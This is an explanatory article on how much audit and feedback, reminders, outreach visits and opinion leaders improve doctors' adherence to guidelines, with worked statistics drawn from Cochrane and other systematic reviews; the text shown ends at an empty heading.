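# Audit and feedback, reminders, outreach visits and opinion leaders: how much they change professional practice

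## The four strategies and how their effects are measured

Audit and feedback (measuring a doctor's work and reporting the result back), reminders (prompting the doctor at the moment of a decision), outreach visits (visiting the doctor at work) and opinion leaders (enlisting a colleague whom the doctor respects) are four strategies that health systems use to bring clinical practice closer to research evidence. Practice can fall well short of that evidence. *Knowledge translation of research findings* (Grimshaw, Eccles and colleagues, 2012) cites a study in which American patients received 55% of the care they should have had, ranging from 79% for cataract to 11% for alcohol dependence. Researchers judge the strategies mainly by adherence, the share of occasions on which a professional does what a guideline recommends.

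Most of the evidence comes from Cochrane, an international non-profit network that prepares systematic reviews of health research. Reviewers set their method in advance, search for every trial on a question, judge the trials' quality and combine their results. Cochrane's Effective Practice and Organisation of Care group (EPOC) covers how professionals behave and how health systems organise care. By August 2011, EPOC had found more than 7,000 relevant studies and completed 80 reviews.

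### Why clinicians depart from guidelines

Ignorance of a guideline is only part of the reason doctors don't follow it. *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) sorts the obstacles reported in 120 surveys of doctors into seven kinds. Some doctors did not know that the guideline existed, or did not know what was in it. Others disagreed with it, doubted that they could carry it out, or doubted that it would do any good. The remaining obstacles were habit and outside constraints, such as short appointments. In 36 of the 46 surveys that asked about awareness, at least a tenth of doctors did not know about the guideline. In all 14 surveys that asked about habit, more than a fifth of doctors named it as an obstacle.

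Advice to stop smoking shows how doubt about results can keep doctors from following a recommendation. Most doctors know the recommendation and agree with it, yet many smokers leave the surgery without any advice. Counselling may raise the share who quit from 3% to only 5%. That is a large benefit across a population, but a doctor who counsels 100 smokers will see about 95 of them continue to smoke.

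These surveys cannot show which causes matter most, because 70 of the 120 covered only one kind of obstacle and all of them relied on doctors' own view of what stops them. Doctors who wrongly believe they already follow a guideline will not report an obstacle. Forgetting is also hard to see in this kind of data. Cabana and colleagues list the lack of a reminder system as an outside constraint, alongside poor reimbursement and too few staff.

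### The strategies, case by case

EPOC (2015) defines audit and feedback as a summary of health workers' performance over a specified period, delivered in writing, electronically or in conversation, with or without advice on what to do next. For example, a family doctor might receive a report showing that over the past three months she gave an antibiotic to 36 of her 80 patients with ordinary colds, or 45%, while the most careful practices in her region did so for 12%.

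Professionals often overrate their own performance, by around 20% to 30% according to research that Grimshaw and colleagues cite, so the doctor may have thought she prescribed sparingly. The report's figures are meant to make that belief uncomfortable. She can relieve the discomfort by prescribing less, but also by deciding that the data are wrong or that her patients are sicker than other doctors' patients. Ivers, Sales and colleagues (2014), in *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions*, treat this second response as something a good design has to prevent.

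A reminder prompts the clinician during the patient's care. For example, a man with diabetes comes in about a sore knee, and when the doctor opens his record, she sees a note that his yearly eye examination is overdue. She knows the guideline and agrees with it, but would have forgotten the examination while dealing with the knee. Reminders can be on paper or on screen. On-screen reminders are the simplest form of decision support, which is software in the patient record that advises clinicians as they make decisions. More elaborate systems can do things like calculate doses. A reminder is of little use to a doctor who thinks the examination is pointless, and that doctor may well learn to click it away.

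A conversation is a more natural remedy when someone does not know the evidence or is not convinced by it. In an outreach visit, a pharmacist might call on a practice to discuss which drug to try first for high blood pressure. These visits are also called academic detailing, after the "detailing" visits of drug companies' sales representatives. According to Grimshaw and colleagues, the visitor typically has 10 to 15 minutes and tries to get across no more than three messages, adapted to the individual doctor. The visitor can answer objections on the spot. Each handful of doctors reached takes up a trained person's working time.

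Opinion leaders also work by persuasion, but the persuader is a colleague. Wright, Law and colleagues (2006), in *A blended knowledge translation initiative to improve colorectal cancer staging*, tried to change how hospitals in Ontario examined bowel cancers. To judge how far a tumour has spread, a pathologist should examine at least 12 lymph nodes from the tissue the surgeon removes. In Ontario only 27% of patients had that many examined. The researchers wrote to 1,243 surgeons and pathologists asking which colleagues were knowledgeable, taught well and treated others as equals, and whose advice on bowel cancer they valued. They classed anyone whom colleagues named on all of these criteria as an opinion leader.

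A highly regarded cancer surgeon then lectured at 42 hospitals. At 21 of them, the surgeon also met the local opinion leader privately for 15 to 30 minutes to discuss local obstacles. The surgeon left a kit with slides, pocket cards and posters showing a colon with the number 12 across it. The opinion leader was then meant to spread the message.

The theory behind this is that people follow those they respect, whatever their job title. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates opinion leaders from "champions", whom managers appoint and whose influence may rest on managerial authority. *Role for opinion leaders in promoting evidence-based surgery* (Young, Hollands and colleagues, 2003) surveyed 418 Australasian surgeons. Of these, 88% agreed that opinion leaders could change their practice, and more rated opinion leaders "very influential" (38%) than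 clinical audit (27%) or guidelines (24%). These figures measure what surgeons believe influences them, which is a weak guide to what changes their practice. Most of the surgeons could not name a local opinion leader in their own specialty. Similarly, 39 of the 81 hospitals in Ontario did not produce one.

Real programmes rarely use only one strategy. The Ontario project combined a lecture, which was close to an outreach visit, with printed reminders and an opinion leader. Any strategy that accompanies the one under test is a co-intervention, and what a trial measures depends on which groups receive it. Both groups of Ontario hospitals got the lecture, so comparing them would show the combined effect of adding the local leader and the reminder kit, but not which of the two mattered.

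### Measuring the effect in one trial

The basic measure is the risk difference, which is adherence in the intervention group minus adherence in the control group, in percentage points. Statisticians use "risk" for any probability, including that of something good. The control group often receives usual care, meaning whatever would have happened without the strategy.

Suppose that adherence rises from 50% to 60% among doctors who receive feedback, and from 50% to 54% among those who do not. The strategy gets credit for 6 points and not for 10, because 4 points would have come anyway, from a new guideline perhaps, or from the knowledge that researchers were watching. Reviewers usually go one step further and subtract any difference between the groups that existed beforehand:

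adjusted risk difference = (intervention − control, after) − (intervention − control, before)

In this example, the adjusted risk difference is (60 − 54) − (50 − 50) = 6 points. Had the feedback group started at 53%, the plain risk difference would still be 6, but the adjusted one would be only 3. Randomisation evens out starting points on average, but when few units are randomised, the groups can still start far apart. Some of the trials that Flodgren and colleagues reviewed randomised as few as six hospitals. Where a trial had no baseline measurement, the reviewers had to use the plain difference.

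The measured effect of a strategy depends on what the control group receives, as a trial in 28 Minnesota hospitals shows. Guadagnoli, Soumerai and Gurwitz (2000), in *Improving discussion of surgical treatment options*, asked breast cancer patients whether their surgeon had discussed the options with them. The share who said no fell from 33% to 17% in hospitals with opinion leaders, and by a similar amount in the control hospitals, which had received feedback on their performance but had no opinion leader. The researchers concluded that opinion leaders seemed as effective as feedback. It is just as possible that Minnesota's surgeons were changing anyway and neither strategy had much effect. The trial had no group under usual care, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

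Percentage points are easy to confuse with relative change, which divides the gain by the control group's level, and with the odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 60% adherence means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio divides the odds in the intervention group by those in the control group. The same 6-point gain looks very different on these scales:

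| Control group | Intervention group | Risk difference | Relative change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 6 points | +150% | 2.67 |
| 54% | 60% | 6 points | +11% | 1.28 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | +7% | 2.67 |

An increase in adherence from 4% to 10% can truthfully be described as a 150% improvement, even though 90% of patients still go without the recommended care. Odds ratios have a statistical advantage because applying one never gives a predicted percentage above 100, but readers tend to interpret them as "times as likely". That interpretation is impossible in the bottom row, because someone who already does something 90% of the time cannot become 2.67 times as likely to do it.

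### Why trials randomise doctors and not patients

Drug trials can randomise individual patients. If a trial of feedback did this, a doctor who had read a report on her antibiotic prescribing would apply what she learned to patients in both groups, so the control group would get some of the benefit. Statisticians call this contamination, and it makes a strategy look less effective than it is. Trials of these strategies therefore usually randomise groups, or clusters, such as all of a doctor's patients, a practice or a hospital. Wright and colleagues randomised hospitals for this reason.

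The cost is statistical. Patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment, so the fiftieth patient adds less information than the first. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses how alike they are, as the share of all the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. At 0, patients of one doctor are no more alike than strangers; at 1, they all get identical treatment. The design effect converts this into a loss of sample size:

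design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of patients per cluster. With 50 patients per doctor and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. A trial with 1,000 patients then carries the information of about 290 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 3.45). Those 1,000 patients belong to 20 doctors, and following more patients of the same 20 would help surprisingly little. However many the researchers added, they could never get beyond the equivalent of 400 (20 ÷ 0.05). More doctors are what such a trial needs.

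This matters a great deal when effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, an ordinary trial needs about 1,560 patients per group. Multiplying by 3.45 raises that to roughly 5,400 patients, or 108 doctors, per group. Few trials are that large. Grimshaw and colleagues note that most cluster trials are large enough to detect gains of 10 to 20 percentage points, and the Ontario team planned its trial to detect a doubling, from 27% to 54%. A single trial that finds "no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence that a strategy does nothing, which is much of the reason for pooling trials.

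Some researchers analyse patients as if they were independent, which makes results look more precise than they are. Five of the 24 trials in the review by Flodgren and colleagues had this error. The reviewers kept these trials' effects but left out their P values and confidence intervals.

### From many trials to one figure

The same review shows how a literature search is usually turned into a single main result. For the 2019 update, the team screened 3,671 references, read 45 studies in full and found six new trials that met the criteria, which brought the total to 24. They expressed every outcome so that a higher figure meant better practice. Where the aim was fewer episiotomies (surgical cuts during childbirth), for example, they counted the women who did not have one. They then took the median effect within each trial. A trial with four outcomes and effects of 2, 4, 8 and 20 points would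 enter the calculation as 6, halfway between the middle two. The median of these figures across all trials became the result of the review.

The interquartile range (IQR) accompanies the median and covers the middle half of the results. If five trials found effects of 1, 3, 5, 9 and 20 points, the median is 5 and the IQR runs from 3 to 9. The IQR describes how much trials differ from one another, whereas a confidence interval describes how uncertain an average is. A strategy can therefore have a well-established average and a very wide IQR.

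A single trial with an unusually large effect has little influence on the median, but a trial with 60 patients counts as much as one with 6,000. A meta-analysis calculates a pooled mean that gives more weight to more informative trials. For cluster trials, the weight should depend on the sample size after correction for the design effect, and reviewers often have to estimate the ICC because the trial report omits it. The two methods can give very different results. *Audit and feedback*, the current Cochrane review (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2026), reports a median improvement of 2.7 points and a pooled mean of 6.2.

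Pooling makes most sense when trials estimate roughly the same effect. Heterogeneity is variation between trial results beyond what chance would produce, and I² is the percentage of the total variation that it accounts for. An I² of 75% means that about a quarter of the variation is due to chance and the rest to real differences between the trials. I² does not measure the size of those differences in percentage points, and very large trials can produce a high I² even when their results are close together. Flodgren and colleagues judged their trials too varied in setting and targeted behaviour to pool, so they used medians instead.

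Meta-regression tests whether features of trials, such as low adherence at the start or feedback from a known colleague, are associated with larger effects and might explain heterogeneity. Researchers did not assign these features at random, so the results are correlations. Comparisons between strategies need the same caution. Grimshaw and colleagues point out that researchers tend to test the strategy they expect to suit the problem. A higher median effect for one strategy than another may therefore partly reflect easier problems.

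Cochrane reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate how much they trust each estimate. "High" certainty means that further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in the estimate. "Moderate" means that further research may well change the estimate, "low" means that it probably will, and "very low" means that the estimate is very uncertain. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and loses levels for any of five problems: bias in the trials, inconsistent results, imprecision, indirectness (the trials addressed a somewhat different question) and signs that unfavourable trials went unpublished. Flodgren and colleagues rated their main estimate for adherence as moderate, one level below high, because more than half of the trials had a moderate or high risk of bias.

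## Systematic reviews of audit and feedback

Cochrane reviewers have been pooling trials of audit and feedback for more than 25 years. The current edition of *Audit and feedback*, dated June 2026, is a reissue of the March 2025 edition, with the same number of trials, estimates and conclusions in its abstract. Both editions analyse only trials found by a search that ended in June 2020. The reviewers searched again in February 2022, but they listed the trials they found as "awaiting classification" and did not analyse them.

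### What the current review covers

The review includes 292 randomised trials, about twice as many as the 2012 edition. Doctors received the feedback in 237 of them (81%). Prescribing was the most common target (138 trials), followed by test-ordering (103). Only 26 trials took place in low- or middle-income countries, so the results apply mainly to doctors in richer countries.

The reviewers rated 133 trials as having a low risk of bias, 113 as high and 41 as unclear, which leaves five unaccounted for. These shares are 46%, 39% and 14%. Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, rated 34% of 62 earlier trials as low risk, 19% as high and 47% as unclear. Much of the increase in high-risk ratings may be due to reviewers reaching a verdict more often, rather than to a decline in trial quality.

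Trials rarely tested feedback alone. Of the 678 trial arms (the groups that the trials compared), 377 included education for clinicians and 100 included reminders. The reviewers also counted specific techniques for changing behaviour, such as setting a goal or comparing a doctor with her peers, and found an average of 5.2 per arm, with 29 in one arm. The review's main figures therefore describe feedback together with whatever the researchers added to it, and trials with more added interventions tended to have larger effects.

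The 2006 edition of *Audit and feedback* reported a median effect of 4 points (IQR −0.8 to 9) for feedback alone and 5.7 points (IQR 0.85 to 13.6) for feedback combined with strategies such as reminders or outreach visits. The two figures come from different trials, so the 1.7-point gap is not a reliable measure of what the extra strategies added. For example, feedback plus educational meetings had a median effect of only 1.5 points across five comparisons, but it seems unlikely that the meetings made feedback less effective.

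### Why the median and the mean differ

In the current review, the median risk difference between feedback and control groups was 2.7 percentage points (IQR 0.0 to 8.6) across 558 outcomes from 177 trials. The pooled mean was 6.2 points (95% CI 4.1 to 8.2), which is more than double the median. The median also falls below the confidence interval for the mean.

Five invented trials show how this can happen. The effective sample size is the number of patients after correction for the design effect.

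| Trial | Effect on each outcome (points) | Average effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 300 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 200 |

The median of the nine outcomes, the middle value when they are put in order, is 2. Their simple mean is 4.3 because the effect of 20 in trial E raises it. The median would still be 2 if the effect in trial E had been 8 or 80.

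Trial A supplies five of the nine outcomes, so it has a lot of influence on the mean. If each trial counts once, through its average effect, the mean rises to 7. Weighting the trials by effective sample size raises it further, to 8.6, because the two largest trials have the largest effects. Weighting can also lower the mean. If trial A had 400 patients and the others had 100 each, the weighted mean would be just under 5.

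The two Cochrane figures differ in all of these respects. The median treats the 558 outcomes as a single list. For the mean, Noah Ivers's team planned to keep trials with many outcomes from dominating. Their protocol, *Update of a Cochrane Systematic Review*, describes drawing a random sample of trials, drawing outcomes from within those trials, and repeating the process many times. The team then weighted the results by effective sample size.

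Skewed results must explain part of the gap, because the upper quartile is 5.9 points above the median and the lower quartile is only 2.7 below it. But by a rough calculation, the top quarter of outcomes would have to average about 20 points for a simple mean of the whole list to reach 6.2. Effects that large do occur. In one trial in the 2006 edition, the share of pharmacists' customers who got advice on preventing skin cancer rose from 0% to 70%. The reviewers left this trial out of their main analysis because they judged it too unlike the rest. Including it would have added about 1 point to a simple mean of the 64 comparisons and almost nothing to the median. Still, 20 points is a high average for a quarter of the outcomes, so the weighting and the treatment of trials with many outcomes probably contributed too.

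For a hospital planning a single feedback programme, the median and the IQR are the most useful figures. Half of the outcomes in these trials improved by 2.7 points or less, and about a quarter did not improve at all. The mean is more useful to a health ministry that plans to run many programmes and cares about the total. If 100 programmes each covered 1,000 decisions about patients, a mean gain of 6.2 points would bring 6,200 more decisions into line with guidelines. Using the median would give only 2,700, because it does not reflect how much the few very successful programmes add.

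The effect of a single programme can easily fall outside the confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2. The mean is also more exposed to bias than the median, because it would be distorted much more if the trials with the largest effects were the least reliable. The reviewers rated the certainty of the mean as moderate.

People sometimes quote the mean on its own. EMPHN's *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026), an article from a primary care network in Melbourne, gives 6.2 points as the average improvement and adds that this translates into substantial gains in patient outcomes at population scale. The average is the right figure for a population, but an individual practice will probably improve by less. The claim about patients also needs other evidence, because the review measured only what professionals did.

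The reviewers also report an odds ratio of 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 1.64), which can be used to estimate the gain from a particular baseline. At this ratio, adherence would rise from 50% to 59.5%, but from 90% to only 93%.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

The median has fallen with every edition since 2003:

| Edition | Search ended | What the median summarises | Median (points) | IQR |
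|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | January 2001 | 47 trials | 7 | 2 to 11 |
| 2006 | January 2004 | 49 trials | 5 | 3 to 11 |
| 2012 | December 2010 | 62 trials | 4 | 1 to 16 |
| 2025, reissued 2026 | June 2020 | 558 outcomes from 177 trials | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 |

The apparent loss of more than half of feedback's effect may reflect changes in the review's methods. The 2006 edition included any trial in which feedback was one component of a package. The 2012 edition required feedback to be the core of the package and gave more weight to trials with more clinicians. The current edition again accepts feedback as one component among others.

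Ivers and colleagues applied one method to the 98 comparisons between feedback and usual care, from trials in the 2012 edition, that reported whether clinicians followed a recommendation. They put the comparisons in order of publication and recalculated the unweighted median effect as they added each batch. The median was 5.7 percentage points for the 51 comparisons published by 2002, 3.5 for the 86 published by 2006, and 4.4 for all 98. They judged that the estimate had been stable since 2003. Year of publication did not explain a significant part of the variation between trials.

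The cumulative median fell from 5.7 to 3.5 points and then rose to 4.4, so "stable" overstates how steady it was. A cumulative median can also hide a change in the newest trials, because it still includes the older ones. At most 25 of the first 51 results can be below their median of 5.7. For the median of 86 results to be 3.5, at least 43 of them must be 3.5 or lower, so at least 18 of the 35 new results must be. The comparisons added between 2002 and 2006 therefore had a median of 3.5 points or less. By the same reasoning, at least half of the last 12 comparisons found 4.4 points or more.

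The results dipped and then recovered rather than declining steadily. The dip may be due to chance, because the median of 51 results this spread out is uncertain by at least 2 points in either direction.

Large effects did not become rarer either. In the 2006 edition, 18 of 64 comparisons (28%) showed a gain of more than 10 points. In the 2014 analysis, 27 of 98 (also 28%) showed a gain of at least 10 points. This is only weak evidence against a decline, because many of the same trials are in both sets.

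The latest fall, from about 4 points to 2.7, coincided with a bigger change in method. Earlier editions used one result from each comparison, either the primary outcome or, if the researchers had not named a single primary outcome, the median. For example, one trial of heart care had twelve outcomes but appears as a single median in the data table that Cochrane EPOC published for the 2006 edition. Under the current method, such a trial can contribute twelve separate results.

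In the invented trials above, taking one figure per trial gives results of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 20, with a median of 4, whereas including every outcome from the same trials gives a median of 2.

The new method lowers the median only if trials with many outcomes have smaller effects, or if secondary outcomes improve less than primary ones. The second seems likely, because a primary outcome is usually the practice the researchers most wanted to change, and some researchers may have chosen theirs after seeing which result looked best. The protocol also allowed control groups that received some other improvement strategy, which would reduce the difference between groups.

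A real decline is still possible, because feedback has less to correct if usual care has improved since the 1990s. Testing this would require applying the 2012 method to the trials published since then. Until someone does that, chance and changes in method best explain the fall from 7 points to 4, and counting every outcome probably explains much of the fall to 2.7.

### Whether to keep testing feedback against usual care

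Based on their analysis, Ivers and colleagues argued that researchers should stop comparing feedback with usual care for common conditions in common settings. Randomising clinicians to a control group is easiest to justify when nobody knows which group will do better, and after so many trials little of that uncertainty remained. Each further trial used money and effort that could have gone into finding out how to make feedback work better.

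Ivers and colleagues also thought researchers were failing to learn from earlier trials. In 47% of the 62 trials, clinicians received feedback only once. In 61%, the feedback came with neither a specific goal nor a plan for reaching it. None of the 32 trials published after 2002 provided both, even though the few earlier trials that did had good results. Ivers and colleagues wanted trials that compare different versions of feedback directly, except for settings, professions and practices that earlier trials had neglected, where they thought a few trials against usual care would be enough.

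The argument is persuasive about whether feedback works on average, but weaker about whether a particular programme works. Ivers and colleagues themselves note in *No more 'business as usual'* that about a quarter of feedback interventions had no effect or a negative one. A health service can't tell from a stable median whether its programme will be among them. The 2006 Cochrane reviewers concluded that their results "do not support mandatory or unevaluated use of audit and feedback". Evaluating a programme properly requires a comparison with clinicians who don't receive it.

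Like the Minnesota trial of breast cancer surgeons, direct comparisons between versions of feedback lack a usual-care group, so equal gains in both groups are hard to interpret.

Direct comparisons also need to be very large. Detecting the rise from 50% to 55% in the previous section's example required about 108 doctors per group. Two versions of feedback could plausibly differ by only 2 percentage points, and detecting a difference between 50% and 52% would take about 680 doctors per group under the same assumptions. Ivers and colleagues acknowledge that such trials must be able to detect small effects, but few research teams can recruit that many doctors.

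More than 100 relevant trials appeared between the 2012 edition and the protocol for its update, and they were not all redundant. In 2014, Ivers and colleagues criticised researchers for continuing to test one-off feedback when repeated feedback seemed to work better. The current Cochrane review, which includes many more trials, found that repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Both findings are correlations across trials and either could be wrong, but the reversal suggests that the subject was less settled than it looked in 2014.

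A trial with three groups avoids some of these problems. Two groups receive different versions of feedback and the third receives usual care, so the researchers can see both whether either version works and which is better. However, they must recruit a third group of clinicians.

### Feedback on antibiotic prescribing

A review that pools feedback on everything from blood tests to vaccinations is hard to apply to any one of them. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, looked at a single problem. They searched for trials up to May 2024, four years later than the Cochrane review, and included 56. They compared groups with and without feedback on four outcomes:

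| Outcome | Trials | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume of antibiotics | 21 | 11% | 5% to 16% | 97% |
| Starting an unnecessary antibiotic | 16 | 23% | 13% to 32% | 72% |
| Courses that are too long | 4 | 13% | 6% to 19% | 86% |
| Choosing a broad-spectrum antibiotic | 17 | 17% | 7% to 25% | 96% |

These are relative reductions, so their size in percentage points depends on how much doctors prescribed to begin with. The family doctor in the previous section gave antibiotics to 45% of her patients with ordinary colds. Antibiotics do nothing for a cold, so all of those prescriptions were unnecessary. A 23% relative reduction would take her from 45% to about 35%:

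45% × (1 − 0.23) = 34.7%

That is a gain of about 10 points in adherence, and the confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14.

Other doctors' prescribing rates before an intervention vary widely, ranging from 13.5% to 80% in *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, a review of 17 trials of various methods. If all of those prescriptions were unnecessary, a 23% reduction would lower the rate by about 3 percentage points at the bottom of that range and 18 at the top. Some of them will have been justified, so the real gains would be smaller. In the same review, trials that ended with prescribing rates below 20% found no significant effects, perhaps because there was little left to reduce.

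Most of the difference between the 10-point gain and Cochrane's mean of 6.2 comes from the choice of baseline. At a baseline of 27%, the same relative reduction gives a gain of 6.2 points. The Cochrane review also looked at prescribing separately and found effects similar to those for feedback in general. Antibiotics may be a good target because many doctors overprescribe them, rather than because doctors respond unusually well to feedback about them.

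The 11% reduction in total antibiotic prescribing is harder to interpret because it may include prescriptions that patients needed. The figure for unnecessary prescriptions avoids this problem, although the trials did not all define "unnecessary" in the same way.

Xu and colleagues also found that trials did not consistently check whether clinicians had received the feedback as intended. When a programme failed, the feedback may therefore have been ineffective, or clinicians may not have opened the report. Results still varied between trials, as the I² values show, even though the review covered only one type of drug in one setting.

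## Systematic reviews of reminders and on-screen decision support

Doctors can leave a feedback report unread for weeks. They are more likely to see a reminder, because it appears while they are dealing with the patient it concerns, although they can still ignore it. A reminder is also easier to act on because it names one action for one patient, whereas feedback covers months of past work and leaves doctors to decide what to change.

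Reminders seem to have somewhat larger effects than feedback, but the difference is smaller than these advantages suggest. Cochrane's medians for reminders range from 4.0 to 11.0 percentage points, depending on the kind of reminder and on what else the doctors received. These are most fairly compared with the 4-point median in the 2012 edition of the feedback review, because that edition also took one figure from each comparison.

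### Three kinds of reminder

Cochrane has separate reviews for three kinds of reminder, which differ in how a computer is used. A manual reminder involves no computer. For example, a nurse might clip a note to the front of a patient's file when a blood pressure check is due. For a computer-generated paper reminder, a program searches the records for patients who are due for something and prints a note for the file. An on-screen reminder appears as the doctor orders a test or writes up the visit.

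Cochrane's 2019 review, *The effect of manually-generated reminders delivered to providers on paper*, covers 63 studies. *Computer-generated reminders delivered on paper to healthcare professionals* (Arditi, Rège-Walther and colleagues, 2017) covers 35 studies, half of them about preventive care such as cancer screening and vaccination. Cochrane's 2009 review, *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health*, covers 28 studies.

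| Kind of reminder | Search ended | Comparisons | Median gain (points) | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, on paper | December 2018 | 39 | 8.45 | 2.54 to 20.58 |
| Computer-generated, on paper | September 2016 | 40 | 6.8 | 3.8 to 17.5 |
| On-screen | July 2008 | 32 | 4.2 | 0.8 to 18.8 |

The three medians in this table cover different sets of trials, so they don't show that reminders work better the less a computer is involved. The median for manual reminders covers only trials in which doctors received a reminder and nothing else, while the other two include trials that combined reminders with other strategies. When computer-generated paper reminders were the only strategy, their median was 11.0 points, higher than the median for manual reminders.

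Some trials compared manual reminders directly with another strategy, such as reminders sent to patients. Across 14 such comparisons, adherence was a median of 7.9 points lower with the manual reminders. The Cochrane reviewers rated this evidence as low certainty but still advised health services to prefer computerised reminders or reminders to patients where available.

The 6.8-point figure for computer-generated paper reminders may be too high. The median effect was 11.8 points in studies with few patients, compared with 4.9 points in studies with many. Arditi and colleagues could not rule out that small studies with disappointing results were never published. Studies published up to 1990 also had about twice the median effect of later ones (12.4 points compared with roughly 6), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

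Only 14 of the 40 comparisons included a measurement from before the reminders began. Their median adjusted risk difference was 3.9 points (IQR 0.5 to 7). The adjustment probably explains little of the drop from 6.8, because the groups had typically started only 1 point apart. The 14 comparisons were also unusual in that half came from studies of disadvantaged patients, among whom reminders generally had less effect (a median of 4.2 points, against 10.3 elsewhere). Arditi and colleagues suggest that access to care and its cost may limit these patients' care more than their doctors' behaviour does.

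Contamination would bias the results in the other direction. It was a risk in 15 of the 35 studies, where the researchers assigned patients rather than doctors to the two groups.

### Reminders alone and reminders added to other strategies

The effect of a reminder is much smaller in trials where doctors in both groups already received other help, such as feedback, educational meetings or reminders sent to their patients. These trials measure only what the reminder adds to that help.

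| Kind of reminder | Alone, against usual care | Added to other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, on paper | 8.45 points (IQR 2.54 to 20.58) | 4.24 points (IQR −1.09 to 5.50) |
| Computer-generated, on paper | 11.0 points (IQR 5.4 to 20.0) | 4.0 points (IQR 3.0 to 6.0) |

Arditi and colleagues think the other strategies had already improved care, leaving less for the reminder to correct. As evidence, they cite median adherence of 27.4% in control groups that received other strategies, compared with 21.8% in control groups under usual care.

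If "less to correct" means that adherence was closer to 100%, the explanation does not work. Usual care left 78.2% of patients without the recommended care, and the other strategies left 72.6%. If a reminder reached the same fraction of these patients in both cases, its effect would fall only from 11.0 points to 10.2:

11.0 × (72.6 ÷ 78.2) = 10.2

The explanation works better if reminders can correct only some omissions, such as simple forgetting, and the other strategies correct the same ones. Suppose reminders alone can raise adherence from 21.8% to 32.8% and no further. If other strategies have already raised it to 27.4%, a reminder can add at most 5.4 points, which is not far from the 4.0-point gain in the trials. This is only a rough check, because the medians come from different trials with different aims.

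Researchers may also have chosen combinations of strategies for practices they expected to be hard to change. Arditi and colleagues mention this possibility, which also appears in the earlier 2009 on-screen review. If it is right, reminders alone would have done poorly in those trials too.

Differences between the patients may also explain part of the gap between 11.0 and 4.0. Going by the studies that Arditi and colleagues list, disadvantaged patients were involved in 7 of the 13 comparisons that added a reminder to other strategies, but only 7 of the 27 that tested reminders alone. Reminders had smaller effects among disadvantaged patients, which could account for some of the gap regardless of the other strategies. Alternatively, effects among disadvantaged patients may look small because so many of them were in trials of combined strategies.

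A trial could separate these explanations by giving one group of doctors reminders, one feedback, one both and one neither. Researchers could then measure the effect of reminders with and without feedback, for the same practice and in similar patients. Only four of the studies that Arditi and colleagues analysed contributed to both medians.

At least one large trial has tested what reminders add to feedback. In *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback to improve adherence*, researchers added on-screen reminders to the monthly feedback that doctors in 269 Catalan health centres already received. The odds ratio was 1.29, which can't amount to more than 6.4 percentage points at any baseline, so the result is compatible with the roughly 4 points in the Cochrane reviews.

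A health service that already runs a feedback programme should therefore expect about 4 points from adding reminders, rather than 8 or 11. This does not mean that the whole package achieves less than a reminder alone; testing that requires comparing the package with usual care. According to SUPPORT Summaries' *Do on-screen, point of care computer reminders improve the processes of care* (2015), a digest of the 2009 review, on-screen reminders did not have larger effects in trials that combined them with other strategies.

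### The 2020 meta-analysis of decision support

The 2009 review is out of date because most trials of on-screen reminders are more recent. Several of the same researchers worked on a much larger successor, *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020), which covered trials found in searches up to August 2019. It included trials of any on-screen tool that advised doctors within the patient record during care, from simple pop-ups to systems that combine several facts about the patient. Control groups had to receive usual care.

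The main analysis covers 122 trials with 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians. On average, decision support raised adherence by 5.8 percentage points (95% CI 4.0 to 7.6).

The Cochrane reviewers had used medians partly because many cluster trials did not report the figures needed to correct for clustering. When a trial did not report an intracluster correlation, Kwan and colleagues used a typical value from a database of 200 studies. They multiplied each trial's standard error, which determines the width of its confidence interval, by the square root of the design effect. For the design effect of 3.45 in the first section's example, this makes the interval 1.86 times as wide. Their statistical model also accounted for the many trials that measured several practices in the same patients.

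The 2009 figure of 4.2 points is a median and the 2020 figure of 5.8 is a mean, so the increase doesn't show that the software improved. For feedback, too, the mean was higher than the median. Kwan and colleagues compared trials by date and found that effects were 0.8 points smaller in those published from 2009 onwards than in earlier ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% CI −4.8 to 3.2).

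The results for particular kinds of behaviour changed more between the two reviews:

| Behaviour | 2009 median, in points (comparisons) | 2020 mean, in points (95% CI; trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 3.3 (21) | 4.4 (2.6 to 6.2; 68) |
| Ordering tests | 3.8 (13) | 6.8 (4.9 to 8.6; 30) |
| Vaccination | 3.8 (6) | 5.9 (4.1 to 7.7; 12) |
| Documentation | 0.0 (3) | 7.1 (5.4 to 8.9; 25) |
| Other | 1.0 (7) | 6.8 (5.0 to 8.6; 35) |

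Documentation, meaning what the doctor writes in the record, showed the smallest effect in the 2009 review and the largest in the newer one. The 2009 figure came from only three comparisons, so the newer one is much more reliable. A large effect is also plausible because a doctor can often complete documentation in seconds and without the patient's agreement, while changing a prescription may mean overriding an earlier decision or persuading the patient.

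The other differences between behaviours are less certain. Most of the confidence intervals for 2020 overlap, and the ranking depends on the kind of reminder. In the review by Arditi and colleagues, reminders had their largest effect on vaccination, at 13.1 points.

### What a gain of 5.8 points amounts to

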